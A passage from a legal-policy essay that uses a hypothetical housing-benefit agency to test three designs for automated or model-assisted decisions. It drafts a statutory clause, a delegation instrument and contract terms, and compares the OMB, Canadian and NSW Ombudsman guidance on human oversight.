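These protections are weaker than they sound. Laster notes that people who buy shares in a public company consent to its charter only in the sense that they bought the shares. Selling may also come too late. In September 2022 Goosehead appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as its chief financial officer, and the share price fell by more than 21% in a day. Anyone who sold the next morning had already taken most of that loss. They could still put what remained into another company, and they could have spread their money across several companies beforehand. The warehouse worker can't do either, because he has only one claim and only the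 Commissioner can grant it.

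## Setting up a lawful delegation: a worked example

An agency can plan for most of these legal tests before it receives a single claim. Imagine a federal agency that pays housing benefit. It receives 600,000 claims a year, and its statute provides that the Secretary may pay a claimant "if satisfied" that the claimant needs help with the rent. A contractor offers a model that scores each claim from 0 to 1. The score estimates the chance that the household will fall behind on its rent within six months. The agency considers three designs:

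- Design A: the model grants every claim that scores above 0.60 and refuses the rest.
- Design B: the model recommends the same outcomes, and 20 officials sign every decision.
- Design C: the agency writes rules for clear cases, and a program grants the claims that meet them. The 20 officials decide all the others, and they see the model's score only after noting a provisional view of their own.

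### The tests applied

| Test | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Congress validly delegate the power? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can software make the decision? | Probably not without a clause | No issue if officials really decide | Doubtful for automatic grants without a clause |
| May the agency use the contractor this way? | Probably not | Yes, for advice | Yes, for advice and coding |
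| Who decides? | The model | Depends on what officials do before signing | The agency through its rules, and officials for the rest |
| Does the result stay within the statute? | Often not | Only if officials look beyond the score | Yes, if the rules are careful |

The delegation from Congress is valid under every design, because the rest of a housing statute would give "need" enough meaning.

Design A fails most of the other tests. A home-care worker who pays her rent on time every month by skipping meals needs help by any ordinary meaning of the word, but the model scores her 0.15 because she never falls behind. The contractor chose to predict arrears, which is not the statute's test, and nobody was ever "satisfied" of anything about her. A clause allowing computer decisions would fix only the lack of a human decision-maker. If Congress defined need as a score above 0.60, it would repeat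 the defect of the "deserving" clause.

*The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the Ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia, to the state's parliament, gives a similar example of a discretionary payment that depends on age, place of residence and need. A program can check age and address, which normally have a right answer. It can also score need, but the official still has to consider need herself and decide how much weight to give each factor. As written, Design B allows for this.

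Design C's automatic grants are a less obvious weakness. On the tool view, the Secretary satisfied herself about a whole class of claimants when she approved the rule, but a court might reject that view. The people who receive the money will not sue, but an auditor could object or a later Secretary could ask for the money back. After *Richmond*, the claimants could not rely on an official's mistake to keep it. So Design C needs an authorising clause even though its program never refuses anyone.

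The rules can also exceed the statute. A rule that grants every claim where rent takes more than half of income would pay a retired banker with a small pension and $2 million in savings. Adding a savings limit would fix that. A harder problem is that automation can be unfair even if it only helps people. As the NSW Ombudsman points out, a program may mistakenly favour one group more often than another. Even without mistakes, salaried workers with payslips might get their money overnight under Design C, while people paid in cash wait for an official. The agency should at least measure the difference.

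### What four minutes can prove

At 250 working days a year, the agency receives 2,400 claims a day. With 20 officials working eight hours each, the time available is:

Design B: 2,400 ÷ 20 = 120 claims per official, and 480 minutes ÷ 120 = 4 minutes per claim.

If the rules in Design C settle 70% of claims, they leave 720 for 20 officials. Each official then has 480 minutes for 36 claims, or about 13 minutes per claim.

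These figures are overestimates because they leave no time for meetings, training or lunch. If officials spend six hours a day on casework, the figures fall to 3 and 10 minutes per claim. The agency would then need about 67 officials to give every claim 13 minutes under Design B.

If the rules settle a share *s* of the claims, each remaining claim gets 4 ÷ (1 − *s*) minutes. At 40% that is less than 7 minutes, and at 85% it is almost 27. Managers could double the time for hard cases by loosening the rules to settle 85% of claims instead of 70%. But that would add 90,000 automatic grants a year, all in cases the agency had not originally thought clear.

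No court has fixed a minimum time for a decision, and an average is weak evidence of how any one claim was decided. Under Design B, an official who spends one minute on each of 84 easy claims has 396 minutes left for the other 36, or 11 minutes each. Hard cases would then get nearly as much time as under Design C. The four-minute average is her working day divided by the number of claims, so it would be the same if she signed all 120 in the morning.

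The time an official spends on a decision is stronger evidence when a court can compare it with the length of the file. The NSW Ombudsman describes Australian immigration cases in which the Federal Court looked at how long an official had between receiving the papers and deciding. The court overturned some decisions because the official could not have read the material in that time, so there had been no "active intellectual consideration". Four minutes would raise the same suspicion for a 40-page file but not for a two-page form. Thirteen minutes is also short for 40 pages, so Design C does not remove the problem.

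An American claimant would have more difficulty because courts have limited *Morgan*. The staffing figures would still help him argue that the agency's record is incomplete without its logs. The government would answer that its officials are experienced and most claims are simple, which might well be true.

Extra time does little good if officials cannot use it. The NSW Ombudsman's other signs of real human involvement include that officials have access to the source documents, are senior enough to make the decision, have a working understanding of the system, and can reject its outputs and sometimes do.

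### The authorising clause

The simplest clause would permit the Secretary to use a computer to decide claims. The NSW Ombudsman doubts that such a clause would achieve much. It could make the agency complacent about every other legal requirement. A court might also infer that Parliament meant to forbid computers wherever it had not mentioned them. The clause would also leave unclear whether the permission overrides the duty to exercise discretion in each case.

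Replacing discretion with fixed rules also has risks. Under Australia's business names law, a program applies coded rules to decide whether a proposed name is "nearly identical" to a registered one. The program accepted "Central Coast Surf Academy" although "Central Coast Surf School" was already registered. A tribunal upheld several such results, sometimes with obvious reluctance. In three other cases, the tribunal relied on the ordinary meaning of "nearly identical" and overruled the program.

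A clause for Design C could use fixed rules for grants and keep officials for everything else. In plain words, it might provide:

1. The Secretary may make rules describing claims in which she is satisfied that the claimant needs help with the rent. She must publish each proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.
2. A computer program may grant a claim that meets a rule, but only for the full amount claimed. The law treats the grant as the Secretary's decision and treats her as satisfied of the claimant's need.
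3. A program may not refuse a claim or reduce or end a payment. An authorised official must decide every claim that the program does not grant.
4. An official may correct a mistaken grant for the future after hearing from the claimant. The agency may not recover past payments from a claimant who gave accurate information.
5. This section does not limit the use of software to assist officials under any other section.

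The words "full amount claimed" address the NSW Ombudsman's objection to clauses that allow automation only when it benefits the person. A claimant who asks for $600 a month and gets $400 may not regard the decision as a benefit. The clause also expressly treats the Secretary as satisfied, a point that older Australian deeming clauses leave in doubt. If a bug stops the program from granting a claim that meets a rule, the claim goes to an official, so the harm is mostly delay.

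### The delegation instrument

The clause gives power to the Secretary, and her officials need to show that they hold some of it. American courts would presume that she may authorise her own staff, so a signed document mainly serves as evidence of who may do what. It could say:

1. The Secretary authorises every claims officer at or above a stated grade to grant or refuse housing benefit.
2. A claims officer must consider the claimant's statement and evidence. She may depart from a score without asking anyone's permission.
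3. She must write the main reason for each refusal in her own words.
4. She may not pass this power to another employee, a contractor or a program.
5. Only the Director of Claims may approve a model's target, its cut-offs and each new version. The Director must sign each approval and give reasons.
6. The Secretary may decide any claim herself and may withdraw this authority at any time.

The permission to depart from a score matters because, as the NSW Ombudsman observes, an official who follows the machine is unlikely to be held responsible if it is wrong, while one who overrules it takes a personal risk. The rule about reasons follows the Ombudsman's advice, in the same report, that agencies should not let the system that helps with a decision also write the explanation. A paragraph in the official's own words is some evidence that she thought about the claim, but it is weak evidence if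 she pastes the same paragraph into every refusal, so the agency should check for that too.

### The contract

The NSW Ombudsman warns that a vendor may not even have to tell the agency about design choices that affect who gets paid. The contract should therefore deal with them by name:

- Target: The agency decides what the model predicts. The contractor must ask in writing whenever the statute or the agency's instructions are unclear, and must wait for the answer.
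- Cut-offs: The product arrives without any. The contractor may not enter or change one until the Director has signed a decision.
- Updates: The contractor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its training data or its settings. The agency tests the new version on old claims, and the old version stays in use until the Director approves the change.
- Evidence: The contractor delivers a copy of every version and keeps the logs for as long as anyone can challenge a decision. It may not use trade secrecy to withhold either from a court or an oversight body.
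- Payment: No part of the fee depends on how many claims the agency refuses.

This agency should also ask for a different target, since arrears are a poor measure of need. The contractor could train the model on a few thousand claims that experienced officials have decided slowly, under a written definition of need that the Secretary has approved. The score would still be a proxy for need, but the home-care worker who skips meals could get a high one.

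A vendor that hosts one large language model for many customers is unlikely to accept all these terms. The agency could still use the model for smaller jobs, such as finding the monthly rent in a lease, where an official can check the answer against the document.

### Records

For each claim, the agency should keep the evidence, the version of the program or model, any score, and the official's reasons. It should also log when she opened the documents, noted her provisional view, saw the score and decided. For the system as a whole, it needs to keep the Director's signed approvals, the test results and the legal advice. The NSW Ombudsman adds that someone must also keep software that can read the old records and staff who know how to use it.

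The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains to American agencies when AI material counts as a federal record. Under federal law, an agency may destroy a federal record only on an approved schedule. AI material is more likely to be a record if the agency relied on it in a decision or put it into its own systems. Software that a contractor builds for the agency is a record, but an ordinary commercial product such as ChatGPT is not. A log stored in the AI platform is not automatically a record until the agency captures it and uses it for official business.

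The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official at the housing agency could treat a score as intermediary once the decision letter has gone out and delete the best evidence of how the agency reached the decision. The agency can avoid this by making the score and the log part of the claim file from the start. The National Archives' guidance covers only the records statute, so the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit may require more.

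### Warning signs

Officials who almost never overrule the model may be rubber-stamping it, or the model may be very good. To find out which, the agency can withhold the model's recommendation from officials in a random sample of claims, as in the Dane County bail trial. A sample of 1 in 100 would be 6,000 claims a year, or about one per official per day.

Suppose officials under Design B depart from the recommendation in 0.2% of claims when they can see it, but disagree with the model in 8% of the sampled claims, which they decide without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation would then raise agreement by 7.8 percentage points, which is about 46,800 of the 600,000 claims each year. This would make it hard for the agency to maintain that the score is only advice. In Europe, it would also help a claimant argue under the SCHUFA ruling that the score was itself the decision. It would not show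 that the officials were wrong to agree, since the model may draw on information they lack.

Another warning sign is a decision that nobody can explain. A supervisor can pick ten refusals a week and ask the officials why each claimant lost and what would have changed the result. An official who can answer only that the score was low has the same problem as the acting chair of the humanities endowment, who could not say why some grants had survived. The supervisor should ask about approvals too, because an official who looks closely only at refusals may be paying people who do not qualify.

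The agency can detect unannounced changes to the model by running the same 500 old claims through it every week. An unchanged scoring model should normally give the same scores. If the home-care worker's score moves from 0.15 to 0.22 and the contractor has announced no change, the agency should call the contractor that day. With a language model, the agency would have to look for a shift across the whole set.

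### Current official guidance

American federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises them for the president. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement as of late June 2026.

The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to housing. It presumes that AI used in this way to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to document seven practices:

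1. testing before deployment
2. an impact assessment, with an independent review and a signature from the person who accepts the risk
3. continued monitoring
4. training for the staff who use the system
5. suitable human oversight
6. human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, although its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. None of the seven practices requires the agency to check whether the statute lets it hand over the decision. OMB tells agencies in general terms to follow the law and leaves officials' existing authority unchanged. The housing agency could therefore complete every step for Design A and still have no legal power to run it. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so the home-care worker could not sue just because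 the agency had skipped the impact assessment.

Its coverage of the three designs is uneven. Design A is clearly high-impact. Design B is also high-impact if the score is a principal basis for the decision, whether or not a human signs it. The agency might claim that the real basis is the officials' own judgment. The federal personnel agency took a similar position on hiring in August 2026, when it said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, it must normally publish a summary of its reasons, which a claimant could compare with the override figures.

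The memorandum does not cover the coded rules in Design C, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. Those rules produce the only decisions in Design C that no human considers. Robodebt's income averaging was also a fixed rule, so a similar American scheme could probably avoid the memorandum's safeguards.

Federal contracts have separate requirements. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies had until March 2026 to change their procurement policies so that contracts for large language models include terms on those principles. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, also issued AI-specific contract language, effective 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The housing agency would still have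 to write its own terms on targets and cut-offs, because the right ones depend on its statute.

Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into production, and must give people notice before decisions. The assessment sets the system's impact level and has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The directive's 2021 edition also required departments to obtain and keep every released version of a vendor's software, much like the evidence term in the model contract. The Secretariat describes the directive's purpose as transparency, accountability and fairness. A department can meet these worthwhile aims and still lack the legal power to automate the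 decision.

The Australian guidance is the most direct about legal power. The NSW Ombudsman puts "proper authorisation" first and considers that an agency cannot delegate a statutory function to a machine or fully automate a discretion. The Ombudsman recommends a legal audit before launch, preferably by lawyers who did not help design the system, and advises agencies to consider whether they need new legislation. The Ombudsman also urges caution about the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance that express legislation puts the authority to automate beyond doubt.

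| Guidance | Main steps before launch | When the system changes | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Testing, impact assessment, signed acceptance of risk | Reassess after a "significant modification" | General duty to follow the law |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Published impact assessment | Update the assessment if functions or scope change | No rule on subdelegation |
| NSW Ombudsman | Design team with lawyers, legal audit, testing | Monitor, and test again after major changes | The first requirement |

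An American agency can fill the gap itself by adding a page to its impact assessment. A lawyer would sign the page, which would list the section that grants the power, the official who holds it and the provision that lets a program use it.

The Ombudsman's report came out of a case where Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, had not taken legal advice on software it used to help take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. In some cases the agency emptied the accounts. The people who complained did not know software was involved. The Ombudsman suggested that the agency get expert legal advice on the system. Eleven months later it had not done so, because it believed changes to its process had dealt with any legal concerns. The Ombudsman then asked a senior barrister, whose advice confirmed the office's doubts about whether the system was lawful.
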